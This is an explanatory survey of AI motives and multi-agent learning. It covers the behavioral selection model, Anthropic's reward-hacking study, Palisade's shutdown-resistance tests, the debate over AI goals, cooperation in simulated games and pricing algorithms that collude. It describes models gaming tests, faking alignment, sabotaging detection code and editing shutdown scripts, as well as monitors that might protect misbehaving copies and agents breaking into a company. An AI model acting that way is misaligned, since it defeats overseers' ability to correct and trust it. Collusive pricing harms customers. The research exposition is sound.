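But being able to explain a goal is weak evidence of acting on it, since a person can understand a rule and still break it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a more cautious version of Thorstad's point. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from text before most of their other training, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. Natural selection shaped human motives without such concepts already in place.

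Quintin Pope objected to the evolutionary comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution selects genes, which influence how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it does not set the connections in an adult's brain. Those form as the brain learns from a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour. In Pope's account, people learn to like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits, not because a goal from the ancestral environment generalised in an unexpected way.

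On this view, training a network is more like a single person's learning than like evolution. Modern people also grew up in a different environment from their ancestors, whereas an AI system that misbehaves after release has the same training it had before release. Pope's objection greatly weakens the inference from human history to AI. It doesn't rule out wrongly learned goals, because the agent that collected keys learned by gradient descent, without evolution.

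### Motives that would all earn high reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model. In this model, a network contains competing "cognitive patterns", such as goals and habits, that influence its behaviour. Patterns that lead to actions reinforced in training are more likely to influence the AI system after its release. Mallen and Shlegeris use the model to identify which patterns would do best in this process.

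*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, lists three groups. Fitness-seekers want reward, release or something closely connected to them. Schemers have some other long-term goal and seek release to gain the power to achieve it. Kludges are collections of habits that happened to work in training, such as flattering users and cheating on certain tests. Within the first group, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates systems that want reward from "influence-seekers", which want to remain in use even if that means less reward.

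Suppose a system trains on programming tasks and can earn the most reward by fooling the tests. The table shows what each idealised motive would lead to. The third column describes an experiment in which developers truthfully offer the system control over its own reward, and the system believes them.

| Motive | During training | If offered control of its reward | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
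| Reward-seeking | Fools the tests | Sets the reward to maximum | Does what it expects to earn reward |
| Influence-seeking | Fools the tests | Refuses if accepting could prevent its release | Acts to remain in use |
| Scheming | Fools the tests | Refuses if accepting could prevent its release | Seeks power for its long-term goal |
| Kludge of habits | Fools the tests | Hard to predict | Repeats familiar tricks, but is unlikely to carry out a new plan |

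The second column is the same in every row, so behaviour in training can't distinguish these motives, and neither can more reward for the same actions. The starting point matters more in such cases, because under ordinary policy gradient the more common of two equally rewarded options can displace the other.

Redwood Research suggests that simplicity could matter too. A single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a habit that applies to one kind of task. Schemers also have this advantage, but they need to reason further that they should seek reward only as long as it serves their long-term goal. If that condition never makes a difference during training, the extra reasoning might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. These considerations are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are in large models.

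Developers who find a reward-seeker could train it not to take control of its reward. This training might replace the motive with a better one or leave an influence-seeker that passes the test. The second outcome would resemble what happened with Ofria's self-copying programs, some of which evolved to copy slowly only under test conditions.

Developers sometimes use one copy of a system to monitor another, and here too the motives lead to different behaviour. A reward-seeking monitor has little reason to protect a copy that misbehaves, because it is rewarded for reporting the misbehaviour and not for the other copy's success. An influence-seeking monitor might keep quiet if a report could lead developers to withdraw both copies. So whether one copy reports or protects the other might depend on a motive that doesn't show in their training scores.

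Whether a reward-seeker would try to take power from humans also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it receives reward after a single short task, gaining power would take far too long to increase that reward. A system that treats its whole period of use as one task could have time to benefit.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a large omission, which is that AI systems may change their motives by reflecting on them. Such reflection could be the main influence on their motives. Systems with lasting memory could also pick up motives from each other after release, much as people acquire many of theirs from culture.

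### Reward hacking that led to other misbehaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which reports an experiment on how one learned behaviour affects others. The researchers started with a model that had learned to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as a command that makes a program exit as though every test had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.

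At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had never rewarded. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers asked about its goals, its written reasoning involved pretending to share its makers' goals in half of the responses. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

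The most informative result came when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

Because both versions earned reward by cheating, reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that human text associates cheating with dishonesty and hostility, so training the model to cheat against its instructions also strengthened those associations. When cheating was permitted, it no longer implied a dishonest character. Similarly, in the model that could answer as "Alice" or "Bob", rewarding one habit made the rest of a persona more common.

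The sabotage was therefore probably a by-product, and it can be explained without assuming that the model wanted reward. The experiment also doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where using them earned reward.

### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested language models more directly for self-preservation in 2025. The models worked through simple mathematics problems on a computer. After a few problems, a message warned that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. The models could find and change the shutdown script.

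Several models interfered with the shutdown, sometimes after an explicit instruction to allow it. A later version of the study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording of the instruction.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation than a desire to survive, which was that the models' instructions conflicted. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it treated the problems as its main task. When the researchers stated that allowing shutdown had priority, Gemini and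 OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped interfering. The models also complied every time when their task was to shut themselves down.

Both groups' findings are compatible with a weak form of Omohundro's argument. An agent trying to finish a task can interfere with shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing, even if it places no value on its own survival. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, assumes only that a machine has the goal of playing good chess and that it doesn't play when it is off. A fixed drive for self-preservation, by contrast, should not disappear when someone clarifies the instructions. The 97% figure is still a practical problem, because users can't be expected to anticipate every conflict between instructions.

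### The dispute over whether AI systems have goals

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have both because they descend from social animals that competed for status and survival. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so making them more intelligent gives them no reason to dominate anyone.

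Maarten Boudry's July 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?* extends this argument. He thinks the word "goal" covers two very different things. Evolved animals have lasting drives that apply in every situation, along with a sense of self and a strong impulse to preserve it, while AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the task someone gives them and do nothing without one. In his view, even a language model that deceives people only imitates deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions either, but its genes spread through the deception, whereas deceiving people has no effect on a released model's future copies.

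That last claim is too strong, because a habit such as flattery can carry over into the next model if users like it. But most present systems don't have offspring whose numbers depend on each deception.

Boudry also draws on the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that developers select parameters, architectures and training methods rather than whole systems struggling to survive. He adds that a modern AI product can combine dozens of specialised models that start up for one task and then stop. It is hard to say which part of such a product would have a lasting interest in its own survival.

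Much of this concerns drives that an agent has for their own sake, which Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on. His argument applies even to an agent that only has a task from a user, if the agent can make plans and nothing in its training or instructions rules out a harmful step. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on an evaluation that people had given them. Boudry's case is stronger against predictions that AI systems will seek power with no task at all, though he accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce such systems.

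Boudry also discusses an exchange about *Plan A*, a scenario for the future of AI by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Séb Krier of Google criticised the scenario for assuming that advanced AI must come as a unified agent with its own drives. The group replied that AI developers routinely speak of AI motives because this helps them predict behaviour, and that its scenario contains many AI systems with different goals. Boudry thinks the reply missed the point, because Krier was asking whether each system has goals coherent enough to count as one agent.

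This disagreement can be partly tested. A system that pursues a lasting goal should find new ways to achieve it when someone blocks the old ones, in both new and familiar tasks, whereas a set of separate habits should break down or change with the context. The shutdown experiments fit separate habits better, at least for the three models that stopped resisting when given a clearer instruction.

Heylighen's August 2026 paper gives a biological reason for the difference. Living things must constantly take in energy and repair themselves or die, so they have evolved many vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection and keep them alive. A language model doesn't maintain the computer it runs on. Its users supply its goals, and its makers select it for being useful. Heylighen therefore expects models to be submissive rather than domineering, and worries more about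 chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

Heylighen also rejects Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, an extremely intelligent system turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that language models learn facts and values together from human text, so a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as a raw material.

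Heylighen is probably right that such a proposal is extremely unlikely in response to ordinary requests. But reinforcement learning can change what a model is likely to do. In Anthropic's experiment, it led a model that had learned from human text to sabotage safety research. Heylighen also expects that a model might try to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he thinks developers can train such behaviour away.

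He also argues that no system could pursue a single goal by working out all the consequences of its actions. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can develop in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has even more possibilities, so a system that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would never finish planning.

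This rules out a perfect plan, but an agent can pursue a goal without one. Chess programs have the single goal of winning, and the best of them beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of those games. They also protect their queens in most positions without listing every threat. An agent that gathered resources or avoided shutdown could use similar shortcuts.

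## Learning agents in simulated worlds: competition and cooperation since 2015

An agent's reward usually depends on what other agents do, so how it treats them depends on more than its own goals. Since 2015, researchers have trained neural networks together in simulated worlds, mostly simple video games, to find out when they compete or cooperate. The researchers chose the rewards, the rules and the other players, but did not program either behaviour.

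### Turning rivals into partners

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues described an early experiment of this kind in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They trained two agents to play Pong, in which players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Each agent controlled its paddle with a separate deep Q-network, a neural network that does Q-learning from the image on the screen.

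An agent always lost 1 point when it missed the ball. The researchers varied only the reward for getting the ball past the opponent, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalised both agents equally. The table gives averages over ten games after training.

| Reward for getting the ball past the other player | Hits before a miss | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
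| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The agents served quickly and often bounced the ball off the walls under the ordinary reward, but hit it straight across the screen under the shared penalty. In some of these straighter rallies, both agents moved to the top edge and passed the ball horizontally almost without end. In others they still missed it, so rally lengths varied greatly.

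The change was abrupt. Rallies at −0.5 were no longer than those at +1, but at −0.75 they were about 65 times as long. At 0 and below, playing could only cost the agents points. The designers wanted long rallies, but the agents could avoid losing points equally well by not playing, so they also learned not to serve. They waited about 400 frames until one of their random exploratory moves restarted the game.

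With a reward of +1, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and with −1 their interests are identical, so neither extreme is a social dilemma. The experiment shows that the same learning algorithm can produce rivals or partners, but it doesn't show what happens when agents have both shared and conflicting interests.

### Scarcity, patience and ability

Two years later, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used the same kind of network to study that case. Their paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), describes two games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate or defect, instead of choosing between two buttons. Each agent learned only from its own reward and treated the other as part of its environment.

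In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and hitting the other player with it twice removes that player from the game for a while. This earns no points but leaves all the apples to the attacker. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam often if apples were scarce or if being hit removed a player for a long time. If apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, the agents had no reason to attack and mostly left each other alone.

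In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised this group bonus or increased the distance. Some wolves met first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

To compare these games with the prisoner's dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took agents trained under peaceful and aggressive conditions, matched them against each other and entered their average scores in a two-by-two table. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with stag hunts and games of chicken. In chicken, a player facing a cooperator scores more by defecting than by cooperating, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

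The researchers then changed the agents instead of the games.

| Change to both agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Later rewards count for more | More attacks | More hunting alone |
| Each learns from a larger store of recent experience | Fewer attacks | Less hunting alone |
| Larger neural networks | More attacks | Less hunting alone |

Patience makes attacking more attractive in Gathering because an attacker can later collect apples undisturbed. The first result therefore seems to contradict Axelrod and Hamilton, for whom cooperation depends on the future mattering enough, but in their model a defector loses later because the other player retaliates. The Gathering agents also chose their actions from the current screen alone, so they couldn't remember an earlier attack and respond to it as tit for tat would.

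Network size had opposite effects in the two games because the harder skill was aggressive in one and cooperative in the other. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The larger networks were better at both of these harder skills. More capable agents therefore shouldn't be expected to be generally kinder or more ruthless. The difference between the games can't be predicted from a payoff table, since both can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

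### A shared resource

With only two players, each can see who is taking its apples. Overfishing and overgrazing usually involve more people, and what each person takes reduces what grows back for everyone. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) modelled this in a larger apple game. An empty spot took about 10 steps on average to grow a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, and 100 steps if only one or two were. If there were none nearby, nothing grew back until the next episode.

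An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

- **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes, the agents moved around fairly randomly, found plenty of apples and learned not to use their beams, which seemed to bring no benefit.
- **Tragedy.** They then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random.
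- **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove each other with the beam for 25 steps at a time. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples could grow back, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

The apples lasted because fighting kept the number of harvesters low, not because the agents had learned restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

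In another version, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while they exhausted most of the remaining map. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made the results more unequal, because the first agent to learn how to guard an area could keep most of its apples. On a map where one area was more productive than the others, the other agents never caught up.

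Perolat and colleagues also tested how many agents would choose to fight if each had to commit to a strategy in advance. Late in training, agents that used the beam scored higher than those that didn't, whatever the mix of players, so self-interested players would all use it. But the group did best when seven players did not use it. A sustainable harvest is therefore poor evidence of cooperation unless we also know how the agents achieved it and who received the apples.

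### Cooperation within competing teams

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment became well known for the strategies its agents invented. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each time step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents received no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

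| Stage | When it appeared | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early in training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 2 | After about 25 million games | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 3 | About 75 million games later | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 4 | About 10 million games later | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building |
| 5 | After about 380 million games in total | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
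| 6 | After stage 5 | Hiders lock every box before building |

Each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, as in an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth was possible only because the simulation let an agent move itself forward while standing on a box and holding it.

Hiders also divided the work, and often each brought its own box to the building site. When they had to lock all the boxes in time, teams of two locked 25% more than a single hider and teams of three locked 36% more. No hider had to give anything up to cooperate. All of them lost a point if a seeker found any one of them, so each gained as much from protecting a teammate as from protecting itself. Competition with the seekers made the task harder, and the shared reward gave the hiders a reason to solve it together.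 In Traulsen and Nowak's model of group selection, by contrast, defectors have an advantage within each group, which competition between groups must overcome.

The agents in the main experiment also used identical networks. Agents with separate networks went through all six stages too, but they needed more training.

### Why independent learners miss reciprocity

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners could both do well by playing tit for tat, but they usually learn to defect, as they do in the one-shot game. Early in training, each agent plays more or less at random, so cooperating does not make the other agent more likely to cooperate in return. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the previous moves were, and both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

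An independent learner treats the other player's current policy as fixed and adjusts its own to earn more against it, without accounting for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns next. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for this effect. A LOLA agent calculates the other agent's next small policy update, then adjusts its own policy to make that update more favourable to itself.

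A small example shows how this can produce reciprocity. Suppose that helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 3. Player 2 helps half the time (*y* = 0.5), and player 1 returns a fifth of the help it receives (*r* = 0.2). Their average payoffs are

V₁ = 3y − ry and V₂ = 3ry − y

Player 1 would save points by returning less help, so an independent learner reduces *r*. Player 2 gets back only 0.6 for every unit it spends on helping, so it is learning to help less. LOLA changes *r* by

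Δr = δ [∂V₁/∂r + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂r∂y)]

where δ is player 1's step size and η is the step size it expects player 2 to use. The first term is the direct effect of returning more help, which here is −0.5. The second multiplies how much player 1 gains if player 2 helps more (2.8) by how much a higher *r* raises player 2's incentive to help (3). The total in brackets is −0.5 + 8.4η, so player 1 becomes more generous if η is above about 0.06. Once *r* passes 1/3, helping also pays for player 2. Player 1 has cooperated entirely out of self-interest.

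Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. LOLA agents usually learned tit for tat. The table gives the average score per round for the learner named on the left.

| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

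A LOLA agent exploits an independent learner to some extent, but the independent learner still does better against it than against another independent learner. LOLA also scores higher than independent learning whichever method the other player uses. If someone copied these two methods in proportion to their scores, LOLA would take over and average scores would rise, whereas in the one-shot game cooperators would die out and average scores would fall.

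A more sophisticated version, which expects its opponent to use LOLA, scored lower against a LOLA agent than ordinary LOLA did (−1.17 compared with −1.04). Foerster and colleagues did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

LOLA also worked with neural networks in the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, earn 1 point for any coin they pick up but lose 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Independent learners took every coin they could, which gives both players an average of zero. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were of their own colour, which works out to 0.6 points per coin if both collect equally many.

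### From LOLA to training with varied partners

The original LOLA agents had direct access to each other's weights, which competing companies are unlikely to allow. When Foerster and colleagues made the agents estimate the weights from observed behaviour, the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's own colour fell from about 80% to 60%.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to influence the other without allowing for the other's influence on it. This can drive the agents away from a stable solution that independent learners would have kept. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored part of the calculation that LOLA's designers had left out. According to the overview in *LOQA* (2024), this method mixes LOLA with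 a more stable one and has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence, while COLA addresses the mistaken assumption about the opponent.

In a second family of methods, an agent plays against another over many of the other's learning steps and is trained to increase its total reward over that period, rather than calculating the other's next learning step. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that avoids LOLA's second derivatives. Its networks take in long histories of play, from which they can detect how the other agent is learning.

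Meulemans and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such agents cooperate. Against a simple learner, the most profitable strategy is the kind of extortion Press and Dyson described. When two agents try to extort each other, each makes cooperation the other's best response, so both learn to cooperate. The population must include some simple learners, because agents learn to extort by playing against them.

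These methods needed two kinds of agent, simple learners that changed quickly and learning-aware agents that changed slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* by using networks that can adapt during a match without changing their weights, an ability called in-context learning. The networks take the whole match so far as input, much as a language model takes the preceding text, so they can respond to an opponent's habits.

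The agents played 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Half the matches were against another learning agent and half were against a fixed strategy that the researchers drew at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, whether they were trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or a new one.

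The researchers then separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a match and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second learned to extort the first, by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a match, and the changes to their weights then made them more cooperative in later matches.

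When two of Press and Dyson's extortioners meet, each gets the payoff for mutual defection because neither changes its strategy. The agents in the third step avoided this outcome because both could still adapt.

Two control experiments support this explanation. Agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learner, and also when the researchers revealed their opponent's identity or strategy at the start of each match. Recognising a partner often helps cooperation to evolve, but here it removed the need to work out an opponent's strategy during play, so the agents did not adapt to each other and could not influence each other's behaviour.

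The new algorithm also shows that cooperation is compatible with the mathematics of selection. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(βQ), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and β sets the strength of the adjustment. This has the same form as the multiplicative weights method, which becomes the replicator equation when the steps are small. The payoff differs, however, because *Q* includes later rounds, in which the other player may respond to the action.

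Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they already adapt to their input and train on very varied material. The evidence so far comes from small networks in a two-player game with two possible moves, and all the matches were the same length. The researchers consider these networks too small to exploit the fixed length, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

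### Evolving an inner reward

In these experiments, designers fixed what agents were rewarded for. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead let part of the reward evolve. Each agent received points from the game plus an inner reward, which a very small neural network calculated from all the players' recent scores. An agent could therefore evolve to be rewarded when other players did well, or penalised when they did better than it did. Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behaviour from game to game, while selection and mutation changed the inner rewards more slowly.

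Groups of five players, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Harvest, apples grew back faster where other apples remained, as in the earlier shared-resource game. In Cleanup, apples stopped growing unless someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earned no reward, so each player did best when someone else cleaned.

| Inner reward | How players were grouped | Cleanup | Harvest |
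|---|---|---|---|
| None | At random | No apples by the end | About 400 points, the result of harvesting as fast as possible |
| None | With similarly cooperative players | No improvement | No improvement |
| Separate for each agent, selected by its own score | At random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Separate for each agent, selected by its own score | With similarly cooperative players | Very high scores | Very high scores |
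| Same for all five players, selected by the group's total score | At random | Very high scores | Very high scores |

When agents had separate inner rewards and were grouped at random, selection was unlikely to favour altruism. An agent whose inner reward favoured helping would clean the water for all five players but collect fewer apples than the four who stayed in the orchard, so its inner reward would be copied less often than theirs.

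Grouping similar players solved this by directing the benefits of cooperation to other cooperators, as Hamilton's rule requires. But to form the groups, the researchers had to measure how cooperative each agent had been, for example by how long it cleaned. This measurement works like a green beard that nobody can fake, which is rare in nature and would be hard to arrange among competing AI systems.

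The shared inner reward needed no such signal. Each game used one inner reward for all five players, so anything it made them do for each other benefited only its own carriers. Selection still copied the rest of each agent according to its individual score. In the selfish-gene analogy, the inner rewards competed to leave more copies, and the winning ones made their carriers generous. Wang and colleagues got this result only because they had all five players share an inner reward and selected that reward by the group's score.

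The inner rewards that worked also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. Harvest seemed to require a more complicated response, perhaps because the agents also had to discourage each other from taking too much. In both games, agents had exact information about everyone's scores, which real agents would often lack.

### How much the designer decides

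One objection to these experiments is that their designers decided the outcome when they built the world. Changing one reward made the Pong players cooperate. Agents in Gathering were peaceful when apples grew back quickly, and a few walls made the shared-resource game unequal. Even the arms race in hide-and-seek depended on details of the design. Fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues made the starting layouts less varied, and training could take much longer when agents could lock objects individually instead of as a team.

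None of these experiments can show how often AI agents will cooperate in general. Researchers chose conditions that could produce an interesting conflict or solution, so a count of peaceful and violent games would mostly reflect what they wanted to study.

But researchers who design a simulated world do not fully control what its agents learn to do. Baker and colleagues did not expect seekers to ride on boxes, and Perolat and colleagues' agents discovered for themselves that fighting could preserve the apples. Outcomes can also differ within the same world. Agents with larger networks fought more in Gathering, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners defected while LOLA agents cooperated. Weis and colleagues produced both defection and cooperation in the same game by changing only the agents' training partners or what the agents knew about those partners.

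Somebody chose these too. A company that deploys real agents makes similar choices for its own, but it usually can't decide how its competitors train theirs. Sellers' pricing agents learn under these conditions. Agents built from language models can also negotiate and make promises, which the players in these games could not do.

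## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high: studies since 2020

Many sellers set their prices with software that learns from past sales. Competing sellers all earn more if they keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the others, so they face a social dilemma. Economists call cooperation between the sellers collusion, or tacit collusion if they never communicate. Several studies have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together without being programmed to. Unlike cooperation in most of the earlier games, this benefits the sellers at the expense of people outside the game, their customers.

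### A prisoner's dilemma with customers

The best-known experiment, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. A firm that lowers its price attracts some of its rival's customers and some people who would otherwise buy nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit, is 1.93.

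The table compares the competitive price with 1.78, a price that pairs of programs often settled on. Its figures follow from the researchers' demand formula. Consumer surplus is the value that customers get from the products beyond what they pay.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| First charges 1.47, second 1.78 | 0.334 | 0.161 | 0.614 |
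| Both charge 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.440 |

For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 1.78 counts as cooperating. If both cooperate, they gain a total of 0.200 and their customers lose 0.275. The customers lose more than the firms gain because some people stop buying.

### How the programs learned

A separate Q-learning program set each firm's price. In each round, the program observed only the two prices from the previous round, chose one of 15 prices ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and received its firm's profit as its reward. It had no information about demand and could not communicate with the other program.

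With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible choices, a program had 3,375 values to estimate. After each round it updated only the value of the price it had just charged:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [profit + γ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round, *p* is the price the program chose, and *s*′ is the new pair of prices. The last term is the highest value the program currently expects from its next choice *p*′. The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment and the discount factor γ was 0.95.

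The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually did so less often. In the main experiment, they still chose at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped each simulation when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0% when profits are at the competitive level and 100% when they are at the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70 and 90%. It was 85% in the main experiment, which they then varied.

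| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Demand varies unpredictably | 70 to 80% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Programs care much less about the future (γ = 0.35) | 16% |

The 16% gain is close to what competitive pricing would give, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price would produce a gain of about 12%. Programs that could not remember previous prices also priced almost competitively. Both results fit the theory of reciprocity.

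### A forced price cut

High prices don't prove that programs are colluding, because the programs could have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To test which was happening, Calvano and colleagues overrode one trained program for a single round and made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that round. The program then returned to its own strategy.

The other program responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, its price dropped to about 1.54. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases they returned to their original level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut was unprofitable once the later rounds were included. On average, it cost the program that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profits.

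When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less before raising their prices again. This looks like punishment, since programs simply returning to their usual prices would not be expected to go lower first. The programs never retaliated permanently. Permanent retaliation would have led to endless price wars, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes, because each program occasionally tried a low price at random during training.

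### True and apparent collusion

In true collusion, undercutting is unprofitable because rival firms punish it. In apparent collusion, which some economists call spurious, undercutting would be profitable, but the programs haven't learned this. Prices can be equally high in both cases.

The profits in the earlier table show how apparent collusion can arise between two programs with no memory:

1. Both charge 1.78, and each estimates that this price earns 0.323.
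2. One tries 1.47, earns 0.334 and keeps charging it. The other's profit falls, so it soon switches to 1.47 as well.
3. Both now earn 0.223. But the first program hasn't charged 1.78 since its rival began to undercut it, so it still estimates that 1.78 earns 0.323.
4. It returns to 1.78. If the other happens to do the same at about the same time, both earn 0.323 again, which seems to confirm the estimate.

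The high price survives because an outdated estimate makes it look better than it is, not because either program has punished the other. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier research had linked to this outcome: little exploration, updating only the estimate for the chosen price, and programs that often make the same choice at the same time. If the programs also calculated what the other prices would have earned, their estimates would show 1.47 to be the better choice whatever the rival does. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that made this calculation learned competitive prices.

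Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that results like those of Calvano and colleagues might only look like collusion. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), they attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration, not to sophisticated programs. They also doubted that forcing a price cut for a single round was enough to identify punishment.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) made the most detailed criticism in *Artificial Collusion*. They simplified the market to two possible prices so that they could examine every strategy. Many of the high prices in their simulations did not depend on reward and punishment. They also showed that prices can fall and recover in the same way after a forced cut even when the programs' strategies are not collusive.

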